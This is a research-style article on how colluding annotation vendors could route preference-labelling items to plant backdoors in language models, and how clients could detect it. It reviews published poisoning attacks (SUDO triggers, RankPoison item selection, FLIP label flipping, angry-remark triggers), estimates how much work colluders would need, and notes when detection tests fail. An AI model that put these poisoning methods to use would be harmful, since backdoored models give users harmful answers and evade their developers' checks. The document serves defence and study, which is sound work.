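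Annotator mistakes explain only part of the disagreement. Differences over length contributed to 44% of the sampled disputes in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. Errors in the responses contributed to 24% and 14%, respectively. Other causes included formatting, vague prompts and whether the model should have refused. In one MultiPref example, a user asks about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejects the idea and the other lists methods.

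A colluder who prefers a harmful answer can therefore look like someone who dislikes refusals, and an honest dissenter can just as easily look like someone with unusual taste. If a client asks about a disputed label, the vendor can truthfully reply that people often disagree about such things.

Disputes are also so numerous that investigating them takes a lot of work. In a dataset of 25,000 items with 250 targeted, a disagreement rate of 24% would produce 5,940 disputes among the ordinary items. Even if an honest annotator objected to every targeted item, those items would make up only 4% of all disputes.

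Items routed entirely to colluding annotators have no dissent, and they don't stand out where unanimous votes are common. In the dataset from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts gave the same answer on 57.8% of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

Individual annotators are also inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator gave clearly different scores on more than half of the near-identical pairs they rated. One person scored the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. A colluder whose vote on a targeted item conflicts with an earlier honest vote could plausibly pass the conflict off as this kind of inconsistency.

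Labels may also differ between vendors without any manipulation. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators often gave votes near −2 or 2, while labels from Translated, which handled the multilingual items, clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A client that sees unusually strong preferences on one subject therefore can't assume that somebody manipulated the labels.

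### When each item gets only one vote

Many preference datasets have no agreement to filter. Zhang and colleagues list one annotator per prompt for both PRISM and HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes an experiment that picks one of MultiPref's four votes at random to simulate typical data collection.

When each item gets only one vote, a single dishonest annotator decides its label, as in the attack that Rando and Tramèr studied. A vendor only has to send that person the items containing the trigger. Even without routing, a dishonest annotator controls the label of every item randomly assigned to them.

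A colluding annotator's workload may not look suspicious. In HH-RLHF, 115 annotators made 169,352 comparisons, or nearly 1,500 each on average, so one person could label 250 targeted items within a normal workload. In PRISM, the median annotator made 19 comparisons, so the same attack would take at least 14 people if none exceeded the median.

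## From agreed wrong labels to a model with a backdoor

A false label that passes the vote and any filter enters the training set with no sign of how it got there. Correct labels outweigh a few hundred wrong ones scattered across unrelated items, but if the wrong labels all fall on items that share a feature, such as the name of one medicine, the model can learn to behave differently whenever that feature appears.

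### Why concentrated errors teach a rule

For each item, a reward model's training tries to reduce a loss, which Rando and Tramèr write in a form equivalent to

loss = −ln σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

Suppose every item pairs an answer that declines a harmful request with one that complies, and let m be the margin by which the reward model scores the declining answer higher. If a share q of the labels in a group of items is wrong, and the model gives the whole group the same margin, the average loss is lowest when

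m = ln((1 − q) / q)

The margin is positive while most of the labels are right and turns negative once more than half are wrong.

The earlier dataset has 25,000 items, 250 of which contain the trigger. If honest three-vote majorities get 10.4% of labels wrong, as before, the margin is 2.15. If an attacker falsifies 250 randomly chosen labels, the share of wrong labels rises to 11.3% and the margin falls to 2.06, which still favors the answer that declines. If the attacker instead falsifies the labels on the 250 trigger items, the margin on all other items stays at 2.15. Every label on the trigger items is then wrong, and training pushes their margin further below zero until training ends or some other constraint limits it.

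The backdoor hardly changes the reward model's overall accuracy. If the model ranks 75% of test pairs correctly and 1% of those pairs contain the trigger, reversing its ranking of every triggered pair lowers overall accuracy to 74.5%.

Enough honest labels on the same subject can undo the damage. If the client has another 200 items about the medicine from a different source, with the usual 10.4% error rate, about 60% of the labels on the subject are wrong and the margin is −0.41. With 1,000 such items, the wrong share drops to 28% and the margin rises to 0.93. Real reward models are neural networks that don't assign a single margin to a whole group, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

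Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, reach a similar conclusion for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. They study a simplified, log-linear model, in which flipping one label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model's current state. The shifts from several flips add up. If B is the length of the largest single shift and μ is the greatest similarity between any two directions, from 0 to 1, then K flips can produce a combined shift no longer than

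B × √(K + μ × K × (K − 1))

The limit is about 16 times B for 250 flips in unrelated directions and 250 times B for 250 flips in the same direction. Wrong labels on items that share a feature push the model partly in the same direction if the feature involves the answer as well as the prompt. A feature of the prompt alone is the same for both answers, so it cancels out.

Yang and colleagues also retrained a small model on 50 real comparisons after flipping seven labels. The retrained model was about 19 times as far from the cleanly trained model as from the attacker's target model. They had built the test so that a successful attack existed, and the test involved no trigger.

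### How few labels reverse a reward model

The founding experiment on backdoors in preference data is Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO" attack. To simulate a malicious annotator, they took conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, added the trigger word "SUDO" to a random selection of prompts and swapped their chosen and rejected answers. They trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and tested each on about 2,200 conversations, with and without the trigger.

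| Poisoned share | Poisoned items | 7B accuracy, no trigger | 7B accuracy, trigger | 13B accuracy, no trigger | 13B accuracy, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
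| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

An accuracy of 50% with the trigger would mean that the reward model ranked answers no better than chance. Below 50%, the model scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Reversing every ranking by the clean 7B model would give an accuracy of 26.9%, so the 27.2% in the last row is almost a complete reversal. Accuracy without the trigger stayed within about two percentage points of the clean model's throughout, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

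The wording of the trigger made little difference. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well. Choosing the most harmful conversations to poison also worked little better than choosing them at random.

### What survives reinforcement learning

A reversed reward model harms users only if the main model learns from it. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the main model writes an answer to each prompt and the reward model scores it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely but penalizes the main model for differing too much from its starting version. The attacker does not directly control this stage, so the attack can work only if the main model sometimes writes a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger and the reward model scores that answer highly.

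This second step was much harder than the first. The finished models answered 224 test prompts, with and without "SUDO", and a clean reward model scored the answers. The backdoor appeared when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data, ten times the share that reversed the reward model, and grew stronger at 10%. The 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at the same point. At 4%, the 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger had already fallen to 30.4%, but the backdoor had not yet appeared, so reward-model accuracy predicts the outcome poorly.

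A 3% poisoning rate was enough to install a backdoor when PPO ran over the prompts twice, although this backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%. It was also enough when the attacker poisoned only conversations about one harmful topic, murder. The resulting backdoor worked well on prompts about murder and poorly on other harmful requests.

By that measure, 250 false labels in 25,000, or 1%, would probably reverse a reward model on the trigger but fail to plant a backdoor in a model trained with PPO. An attacker who cares about a single topic may need fewer labels than one who wants a universal backdoor, but even 3% would take 750 items about the same medicine, which is a lot for one topic.

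The experiment also depended on reusing the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. If a client uses fresh prompts for PPO, none of them will contain "SUDO", so the main model will never be rewarded for answering harmfully after it. But a trigger that occurs naturally is likely to appear in the fresh prompts too.

### Attacks that change only labels

Someone who runs a vendor's queue may be unable to add words to the client's prompts. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected to earlier attacks on similar grounds, arguing that annotators can usually change only the ranking and that odd words such as "SUDO" are easy to spot. Their attack changes only labels. It uses questions that begin with "How" as the trigger and aims to make the model give longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by length.

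They worked with a public dataset of 330,000 preference items about harmlessness and flipped 5% of the labels, or roughly 16,500. Their method, RankPoison, selects the items in three steps:

1. It finds "How" questions on which annotators preferred the shorter answer.
2. It keeps those where a clean reward model gives the two answers similar scores, so that flipping the label does little damage to the model's sense of what is harmful.
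3. From these, it picks the items with the greatest difference in length.

| Measure | Clean training, "How" | Poisoned training, "How" | Clean training, other prompts | Poisoned training, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs where the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 32.9% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
| Average length of the final model's answers, in tokens | 65.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
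| Test prompts where the poisoned model's answer is longer than the clean model's | n/a | 70.15% | n/a | 54.37% |

The last row counts prompts and doesn't measure how much longer the answers were. On average, the answers grew by 24% with the trigger and 14% without it.

The reward model's scores for long answers changed almost only on prompts with the trigger. After PPO, however, the effect spread to prompts without the trigger. The final model also gave harmful answers to 14.3% of those prompts, up from 8.5%, an increase that a client's safety tests might detect.

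The choice of items also mattered. When Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped the same number of labels on randomly chosen items from the first step, the reward model still scored the longer answer higher on 58.6% of "How" pairs, but the final model's answers to "How" questions were barely longer than the clean model's. In a version of the attack without a trigger, RankPoison failed when it flipped 1% of labels and needed to flip at least 3%.

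RankPoison assumes access to the whole preference dataset. An ordinary annotator would lack that access, but a vendor that handles the client's entire upload has it. The attacker also needs a way to judge which label flips will do the least damage, but a public model that detects harmful text worked about as well for this as the client's own reward model.

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh consider a scenario even closer to routing, in which colluding crowd workers label images for a client. The client controls the images, and the attacker can change only the labels. The trigger is a visual pattern that appears in none of the training images. The attacker adds it to a picture after training, for example to make the model classify a truck as a deer.

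Their method, FLIP, first trains a model on images that contain the trigger, to see how a backdoor changes the model during training. It then searches for labels on the clean images that would change a model in nearly the same way, and flips the labels with the strongest effect. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, they got these results on it.

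| Labels changed | Share of the dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images classified as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

The attack's success varied with the trigger and the model. With 1,000 false labels, it worked on just 21% of images when the trigger altered only three pixels, and on 48% with the wave pattern and a different type of network.

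These false labels work through their combined effect on training, and they share no feature that a person would notice. Yang and colleagues exploit the same kind of combined effect in their simplified preference model. Wrong labels on unremarkable items can therefore plant a backdoor, provided that the attacker selects the items together. Simpler ways of choosing images needed roughly ten times as many false labels. Colluders on an open marketplace would struggle to get 1,000 particular images, but a vendor could assign them. Jha and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their result may not carry over to language models trained on preferences.

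### Triggers defined by a kind of prompt

A backdoor triggered by a fixed word works only if a user types that word. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a broader trigger, violent requests from people who sound angry. They generated about 4,700 angry remarks with GPT-4.1, grouped similar ones, and picked a typical one from each group. They added these remarks to violent prompts from HH-RLHF and flipped the labels to favour harmful answers. The false labels affected both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and the DPO stage that followed.

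They then tested the models on violent prompts with angry remarks that had not appeared in training. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

| Triggers used in training | Harmful answers, 1% poisoned | Harmful answers, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" only | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| One random angry remark | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Many random angry remarks | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Many representative angry remarks | 71.7% | 85.6% |

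The model poisoned with "SUDO" is a rough baseline, since the test prompts didn't contain that word. The models with many representative remarks also gave harmful answers to 24% and 28% of normal prompts, about the same as the other poisoned models. The backdoor therefore raised a rate of harmful answers that was already high.

Dutta and colleagues found that variety in the training prompts made the backdoor respond to new wording. In routing, a client's prompts on a topic already vary in wording, so an attacker who falsifies the labels on all of them gets that variety without changing the prompts. But Dutta and colleagues added text to the prompts, so they didn't show that false labels alone would be enough.

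The backdoor also survived PPO. With 1% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of violent prompts with angry remarks not seen in training, compared with 43.7% for the "SUDO" version. The experiments used different models and measured harm differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 5% threshold in Rando and Tramèr. Dutta and colleagues counted harmful answers to violent requests, while Rando and Tramèr compared average scores over all kinds of harmful prompts.

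A trigger can also be a whole subject. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the preference pairs trained two models to criticise AI whenever a prompt concerned AI, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. After DPO, the models assigned a higher probability to the poisoned answer than to its alternative in 98.7% and 99.6% of cases, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. Yet they volunteered such criticism only somewhat more often than before.

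One possible explanation is that DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer likely. A model can rank criticism above praise and still usually write something neutral. Colluders who only vote are also limited to the answers they are given, so if the client's current model never criticises AI unprompted, they can't reward it for doing so. Compliance with harmful requests is an easier target when the client deliberately collects pairs in which one answer complies.

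### Whether the count or the percentage matters

If an attack needs 5% of the data, a larger dataset protects the client because the attacker must falsify more labels. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that this protection can fail. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

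Its main experiments were on pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and inserted documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish. One hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 planted the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

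They found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning. In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger phrase. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to do so more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests after the trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset. For each poisoned example in that test, the researchers included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Such pairs help teach the model to comply only when the trigger is present. In a routing attack, honest labels on other harmful requests could have the same effect as these refusals.

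None of these tests used preference labels. A fine-tuning example contains the exact answer the attacker wants, whereas a preference label records only which of two answers is better. Rando and Tramèr drew nearly the opposite conclusion for PPO, suggesting that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. They based this on comparing two passes at 3% poisoning with one at 5%, which is thin evidence. Nobody appears to have settled the question by holding the number of false preference labels fixed while enlarging the dataset.

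If a backdoor requires a fixed proportion of false labels, an attacker needs ten times as many for a client with 250,000 items as for one with 25,000. If it requires a fixed number, such as 250, both clients are about equally exposed, and the false labels are harder to find in the larger dataset.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor. After Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, they trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. A client would have to know or guess the unwanted behaviour to write these examples, because they directly counter it. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the main finding concerns simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour.

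### Inserted and naturally occurring triggers

The experiments gave their attackers different powers, which affects how much they reveal about routing.

| Work | Training stage | What the attacker changed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then PPO | Prompts and labels | Inserted word |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Reward model, then PPO | Labels | "How" questions already in the data |
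| Jha and colleagues | Supervised training of image classifiers | Labels | Pattern absent from the training images |
| Dutta and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with a further test of PPO | Prompts and labels | Angry remarks added to violent requests |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO | Preference pairs | Prompts about AI |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Whole training examples | Inserted phrase |

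When annotators write the prompts, as they did for HH-RLHF, an attacker can insert a rare phrase and decide how many items contain it. Honest annotators' items don't contain the phrase, so they don't contradict the false labels. Ordinary users never type the phrase, so the backdoor stays hidden from them. But a client that searches its data for strange repeated strings may find the phrase.

If the trigger is a name or topic that already occurs in the client's prompts, the attacker only needs to control assignment and labels. The vendor doesn't need to alter the client's text, so a comparison with the original upload would show nothing wrong. However, the client's data determines how many items contain the trigger, and honest labels from another source may contradict the false ones. Users who mention the name or topic will also set off the backdoor, and some of them may report what they see.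 This matters less to an attacker who wants every user to get bad advice about a particular medicine than to one who wants a private way around the model's safeguards.

Of these experiments, *RLHFPoison* is the closest to routing with a natural trigger, but it made answers longer, which is a much milder change than making them harmful. None of the six used labels alone to make a language model comply with harmful requests on a topic.

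### The work for three colluders

The 5% threshold in Rando and Tramèr corresponds to about 2,130 false labels. With three votes per item, three colluders would each have to label all 2,130 items, for a total of about 6,390 votes. At the earlier estimate of 15 minutes per item, each would work about 530 hours, or 13 full-time weeks.

That is a lot of labelling, but it is possible. Each colluder would do about 40% more than the average annotator for HH-RLHF. If 50 colluders shared the votes, each would cast about 128, which would take 32 hours. Reversing the reward model alone takes 212 items, and three colluders could each label all of them in 53 hours.

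The estimate is for a universal backdoor triggered by an inserted word. If the example counts from fine-tuning also applied to preference labels, 90 items might be enough, and each of the three annotators would need less than 23 hours. Based on the published evidence, the work could therefore take anywhere from a few days to several months.

### Training methods that limit the influence of false labels

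A client can try to reduce the effect of false labels during training without identifying the colluders. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this on the version of their attack without a trigger by discarding the 5% of items with the highest training loss and training again. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. Such a filter is likely to do even less against full routing, because once a reward model has learned the false rule for the trigger, the false labels match its predictions and have a low loss.

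*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a different approach for DPO, called Trim-K, which calculates how strongly flipping each item's label would affect training and removes the K items with the greatest potential effect. The calculation ignores which answer won, so an attacker can't influence it by voting. A gentler version keeps these items but gives them less weight. For a simplified model, the paper proves a limit on how far any K false labels can move the result.

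They say that removing items helps most when the false labels fall on high-impact pairs. A vendor that targets a medicine picks items by subject, and those items may have ordinary scores. If the 250 targeted items in a dataset of 25,000 have typical scores, removing the 250 highest-scoring items would catch only two or three of them.

### From simulated labels to routed ones

All six attack experiments skipped assignment and aggregation and put poisoned data or false labels directly into the training set. This makes little difference for fully routed items, because the client gets the same training example either way.

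Colluders may produce more consistent labels than the simulations did. Rando and Tramèr reversed the dataset's existing labels, so when the original annotator had made a mistake, the reversed label was correct and worked against the attack. Colluders who read both answers and always choose the one that complies would avoid this.

Partial routing is harder to compare with these experiments. When two colluders share an item with one honest annotator, their label passes the agreement filter in HelpSteer2-Preference on about 20% of items. To produce 2,130 false labels at that rate, they would need more than 10,000 items with the trigger, a quarter of the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used.

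## Finding targeted assignment in logs and labels

A client that can't remove false labels during training may still be able to find them beforehand, because targeted routing leaves traces in the record of who labelled what. Colluders can label ordinary items as honest annotators would, but all the votes on targeted items have to come from a limited group of people.

### The records a client needs

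To look for this pattern, a client needs more than the winning labels:

- **Annotator identifiers that stay the same across batches.** Pseudonyms are enough. If the vendor issues new ones for each of 100 batches, 250 items that three colluders share become two or three items per batch, under different names each time.
- **Every vote, including discarded ones.** The filtering of HelpSteer2 excluded about half of all annotations. On a targeted item, a discarded vote may be the only honest one.
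- **Times.** The times at which annotators received and finished each item show who else was working then and could have labelled it.
- **Eligibility rules, with the date of every change.** A rule that applied for one afternoon won't appear in the project's final settings.
- **Skips, reassignments and replacement votes.** These show whether the vendor took an item away from one annotator and gave it to another.

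The vendor produces these records and could falsify them, for instance by listing one person under several names, so a suspicious result is more informative than a clean one.

### When the vendor delivers only final labels

A file with only one label per item doesn't show who voted or how, so the client can't tell who worked together, how many people labelled a topic, or whether their votes agreed too often. The client can only check whether the labels fit the items.

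Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested such checks on FLIP, the attack on image classifiers that changes only labels. One check finds the 20 images most similar to each training image and counts how many have a different label. Its results depended heavily on which model was used to measure similarity. With a model trained on the poisoned labels, the check rated a false label as more suspicious than a correct one only 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 96.7% with a public image model not trained on those labels.

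Finding more false labels didn't always make the retrained model safer. In one of the four attacks, a related check removed the backdoor after deleting 6% of the data, but in the other three, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained.

Checking labels against those of similar items works better against FLIP than against routing by topic. In the attack that made a model classify dogs as cats, 1,416 of the dataset's 5,000 dog images had false labels, so most similar images still had correct ones. If a vendor routes every item about one medicine to colluders, the most similar items also have false labels, so the labels agree and the check doesn't flag them. The client would have to compare those items with items about other medicines.

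Checks that use a reward model have similar trouble. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested such checks on preference data for image generators and found that they caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs when set to flag 5% of clean ones. At these rates, a check on a dataset of 100,000 items with 250 targeted would flag about 5,000 correct labels and find at most about 22 false ones.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that corrupted labels changed the distribution of a reward model's margins even when its accuracy on pairs did not reveal the corruption. The method detected corruption of 10% of labels, a much higher rate than the 0.25% that 250 labels in 100,000 represent. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) traces a model's errors on a validation set back to individual training labels. Its method was better than the others tested at finding labels that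 favoured long or flattering answers, but the client needs validation examples that expose the problem, and so has to know roughly what to look for.

### Who shares items with whom

A client with the full records can start by counting how many items each pair of annotators has in common. Suppose a project has 100,000 items, 1,000 annotators and three votes per item, so each person labels 300 items. Each item is shared by three pairs of annotators, which makes 300,000 pairings in total. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so two people share about 0.6 items on average. If three colluders all label the same 250 targeted items, each pair of them shares at least 250.

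*Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems* (Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues, 2010) provides a formal test for this kind of data. The test uses the hypergeometric distribution to calculate how likely two people with given workloads are to share as many items as they do by chance. Someone who labels a lot shares more items with everybody, and the formula allows for that.

The client also has to allow for the number of pairs it tests. Sharing four items would pass the usual 1% threshold for a single pair, but about 1,700 honest pairs would share at least that many by chance. *Core of communities in bipartite networks* (2017) uses the strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.01 / 499,500, or about one in 50 million, so a pair has to share at least nine items to reach it.

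This cutoff depends on how chance is defined. The hypergeometric formula treats each person's items as a separate draw, so it allows items to have more or fewer than three votes. The expected number of shared items per pair is then 300 × 300 / 100,000 = 0.9, which raises the cutoff to 11. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) compares four definitions of chance and traces their different results to the distribution of shared items that each implies. For labelling, a sensible choice is to shuffle the actual assignments many times, keeping each person's workload and each item's number of votes the same, and compare the real counts of shared items with the shuffled ones.

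The test has high power when there are few colluders but low power when there are many. The table covers the case where colluders do a normal amount of work and the vendor picks three of them at random for each of the 250 targeted items.

| Colluders | Targeted items per colluder | Average extra items shared per colluding pair | Colluding pairs expected to share nine or more items |
|---|---|---|---|
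| 3 | 250 | 250 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | 75 | 16.7 | 44 of 45 |
| 20 | 37.5 | 3.9 | 7 of 190 |
| 30 | 25 | 1.7 | 0.2 of 435 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.6 | Almost none of 1,225 |

With 50 colluders, there is less than a 1% chance that any colluding pair reaches the cutoff. A vendor that spread the pairings evenly could probably avoid detection with 20 colluders. Counting trios doesn't help, because about 30 pairs of items in the dataset would go to the same three people by chance, and 50 colluders would add fewer than two.

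### How many people labelled a topic

Pair counts detect a large group poorly because the evidence is spread across many pairs (1,225 for a group of 50). A client that suspects a particular trigger can pool the evidence by counting how many different people labelled the items that contain it.

Under random assignment, an annotator has a 99.7% chance of not being assigned any given item and a 0.997^250 = 47.2% chance of not being assigned any of the 250. About 528 of the 1,000 annotators should therefore supply the 750 votes, with a standard deviation of about 9. If only 50 people supplied them, the count would be more than 50 standard deviations below the expected value.

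This test also works when the vendor routes only part of the work:

| What the vendor routes to 50 colluders | Different people expected on the 250 items |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 528 |
| All three votes on half of the items | 347 |
| Two of the three votes on every item | 270 |
| All three votes on every item | 50 |

The counts are based on equal workloads. If some annotators do much more than others, fewer distinct people will appear even without manipulation. In that case, the client should again take its expected count from shuffled assignments.

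### Searching for an unknown trigger

A client rarely knows which trigger to test, but it can run the same count for every word and phrase that appears often enough. If it tests 100,000 phrases at a 1% threshold, about 1,000 will look suspicious by chance. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to one in ten million, so a phrase that appears in 250 items stands out only if fewer than about 480 people labelled those items. All the routing patterns in the table are still far below that number. To avoid detection while routing every vote, the vendor would need about 480 colluders, nearly half its workforce.

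The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because many phrases overlap, as when a medicine's name and its usual dose appear in nearly the same prompts. *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) mentions both Bonferroni and a less strict method, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false alarms. The less strict method suits a client that wants a list of topics to check.

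Even a phrase that appears in only ten items can show a pattern. Those items have 30 votes, which would normally come from 29 or 30 different people. If three people supplied them all, the result would pass even the strict threshold. But if 30 colluders each labeled one of the ten items, the count would look normal.

Some triggers have no fixed wording, so the client can also use a language model to group prompts by meaning, then count the people assigned to each group. The client should test both broad and narrow groups, because if the trigger is one medicine and the client tests only "health", thousands of honestly assigned items may hide the 250 targeted ones. The search would also miss targeted items that share no wording or subject. To find those, the client has only the pair counts and checks on the labels themselves.

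After finding a suspicious topic, the client has to work out who might be involved. It can't test every possible group, because each additional person doubles the number of groups. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) addresses the same problem among reviewers of scientific papers. It clusters reviewers by research interests and institutions, then tests each cluster and removes apparently innocent members from the most suspicious ones. A labelling client could start with everyone who worked on the suspicious topic.

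### Comparing people who could have received the item

Even honest vendors assign some items to only part of their workforce. If 250 prompts are in Indonesian and ten annotators read Indonesian, those ten will supply all the votes. The client should therefore shuffle assignments only among people who had the required language and skills and were working when the item was available. Working hours matter because a client may upload all its questions about a medicine in one batch, and the 60 people on duty that afternoon may label them all.

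A fair comparison can still reveal routing. Suppose 60 annotators are qualified to label the 250 medical items. Under random assignment, each would label about 12 or 13, and the chance that a particular person would get none is about three in a million. If ten of the 60 supplied no votes, the vendor would need to explain why.

If the vendor declares only the 50 colluders qualified, the same comparison shows nothing wrong. The client needs the list of qualified people, and the reasons they qualify, before it sends the items, because the vendor can write a later list to fit any assignment.

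Colluders can be hard to detect when they look well matched to their targets, as research on peer review shows. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) simulated a pool in which 5% of reviewers colluded by bidding for one another's papers. With each detection method set to flag 5% of honest reviewers, the best F1 score was 0.322, where 1 means finding every colluder without a false alarm. At these rates, that score means catching fewer than two in five colluders. A test based on how often reviewers bid for particular papers found no colluding pairs once the partners worked on similar topics, because their bids looked normal.

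### Detecting collusion from votes

The counts so far don't include how people voted. Song and colleagues' method, PROCAP, uses the votes to look for pairs of annotators who agree more often than their accuracy explains. The client has to supply each vote with its annotator and item, but doesn't need correct labels.

For every pair with at least one item in common, PROCAP estimates H, the probability that the two collude on an item. It assumes that they always give the same label when they collude and vote independently otherwise, so that

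agreement rate = H + (1 − H) × (agreement rate expected from independent votes)

Two independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of two-answer items. If they agree on 84% instead, H is 0.5. The software alternates between estimating H for each pair and estimating each annotator's accuracy. A penalty sets small values of H to zero. When the software infers the labels, it gives less weight to matching votes from pairs with a high H.

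Song and colleagues simulated ten annotators who labelled every item and were right 70% of the time when they worked independently. When five annotators gave the same random answer as each other on every item, the usual methods got about half the labels right, while PROCAP got more than 80% right if there were enough items. PROCAP also did fairly well when the five colluded on half the items and gave the wrong answer each time. It failed when they gave the wrong answer on every item, because it could not distinguish the honest half from the colluding half.

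PROCAP's results on real votes depended on which model of honest behaviour it used. On a set of bird photographs, it flagged 446 of 741 pairs of annotators (60%) with the simplest model, 305 with a more flexible one and none with the most flexible. Song and colleagues consider the last result correct, which would make the pairs flagged with the other two models false positives.

On photographs of ducks, majority voting was 69.2% accurate. PROCAP raised accuracy to 74.6% with the simplest model, and to 96.7% with the most flexible model and the true share of duck photographs. On judgements about whether documents matched a topic, where pairs of annotators had only about 16 items in common, adding PROCAP lowered the most flexible model's accuracy from 72.3% to 64.5%.

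PROCAP takes the assignments as given and doesn't account for why two annotators are repeatedly assigned the same items. It also needs each pair to share many items. Pairs shared an average of 108 items in the bird dataset and 143 in the duck dataset, but each pair in a group of 50 routed colluders would share only about 1.2. Three colluders who share 250 items would provide enough data, but counting shared items per pair would already have exposed them. PROCAP is mainly useful on projects where a few people legitimately label most of the items together, so that a high number of shared items is normal.

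Chen and colleagues instead remove repeated answers and measure how much that changes the annotators' estimated performance. Removing the duplicates from three matching false votes still leaves one false vote.

### Grouping accounts and testing them with gold items

Yuan, Li and colleagues, in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, combine voting patterns with a few known answers to find accounts that one attacker controls. Their method, SADU, works in three steps:

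1. It scores the similarity of every two accounts, adding a point for each matching vote and subtracting one for each conflict, then takes the average. It multiplies this by a reliability factor, which is 0.13 for one shared item and 0.37 for three, so that one coincidence counts for little.
2. It merges similar accounts into groups until the remaining groups are no more alike than Sybil and honest accounts should be.
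3. It checks each group's majority answers on about ten gold items and marks groups with low accuracy as Sybil accounts. The cutoff was 60% or 70%, depending on the difficulty of the dataset.

In simulations, 60 of 100 accounts were Sybils, which belonged to the attacker and usually agreed with one another. When items had four possible answers and honest annotators were right 70% of the time, SADU found all the Sybils, and 91% of the accounts it flagged were Sybils. When items had two possible answers and honest annotators were right 85% of the time, it found 83% of the Sybils, and 84% of the accounts it flagged were Sybils.

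SADU is of limited use here because it assigns gold items at random and Yuan and colleagues explicitly exclude strategic attackers. Colluders who label ordinary items carefully will answer ordinary gold items as well as anyone else, so even if SADU groups them correctly, it will mark the group as honest. The grouping is also unlikely to work for 50 colluders, since most pairs share one item or none.

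### Training a separate model for each contributor

Knowing where each label came from can also protect training without identifying a culprit. In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) keep each contributor's data separate and train one model per contributor. Each model learns from its own contributor's labeled images and from everyone else's images without their labels. The models then vote on each new image, so a backdoor planted by one contributor should affect only one vote.

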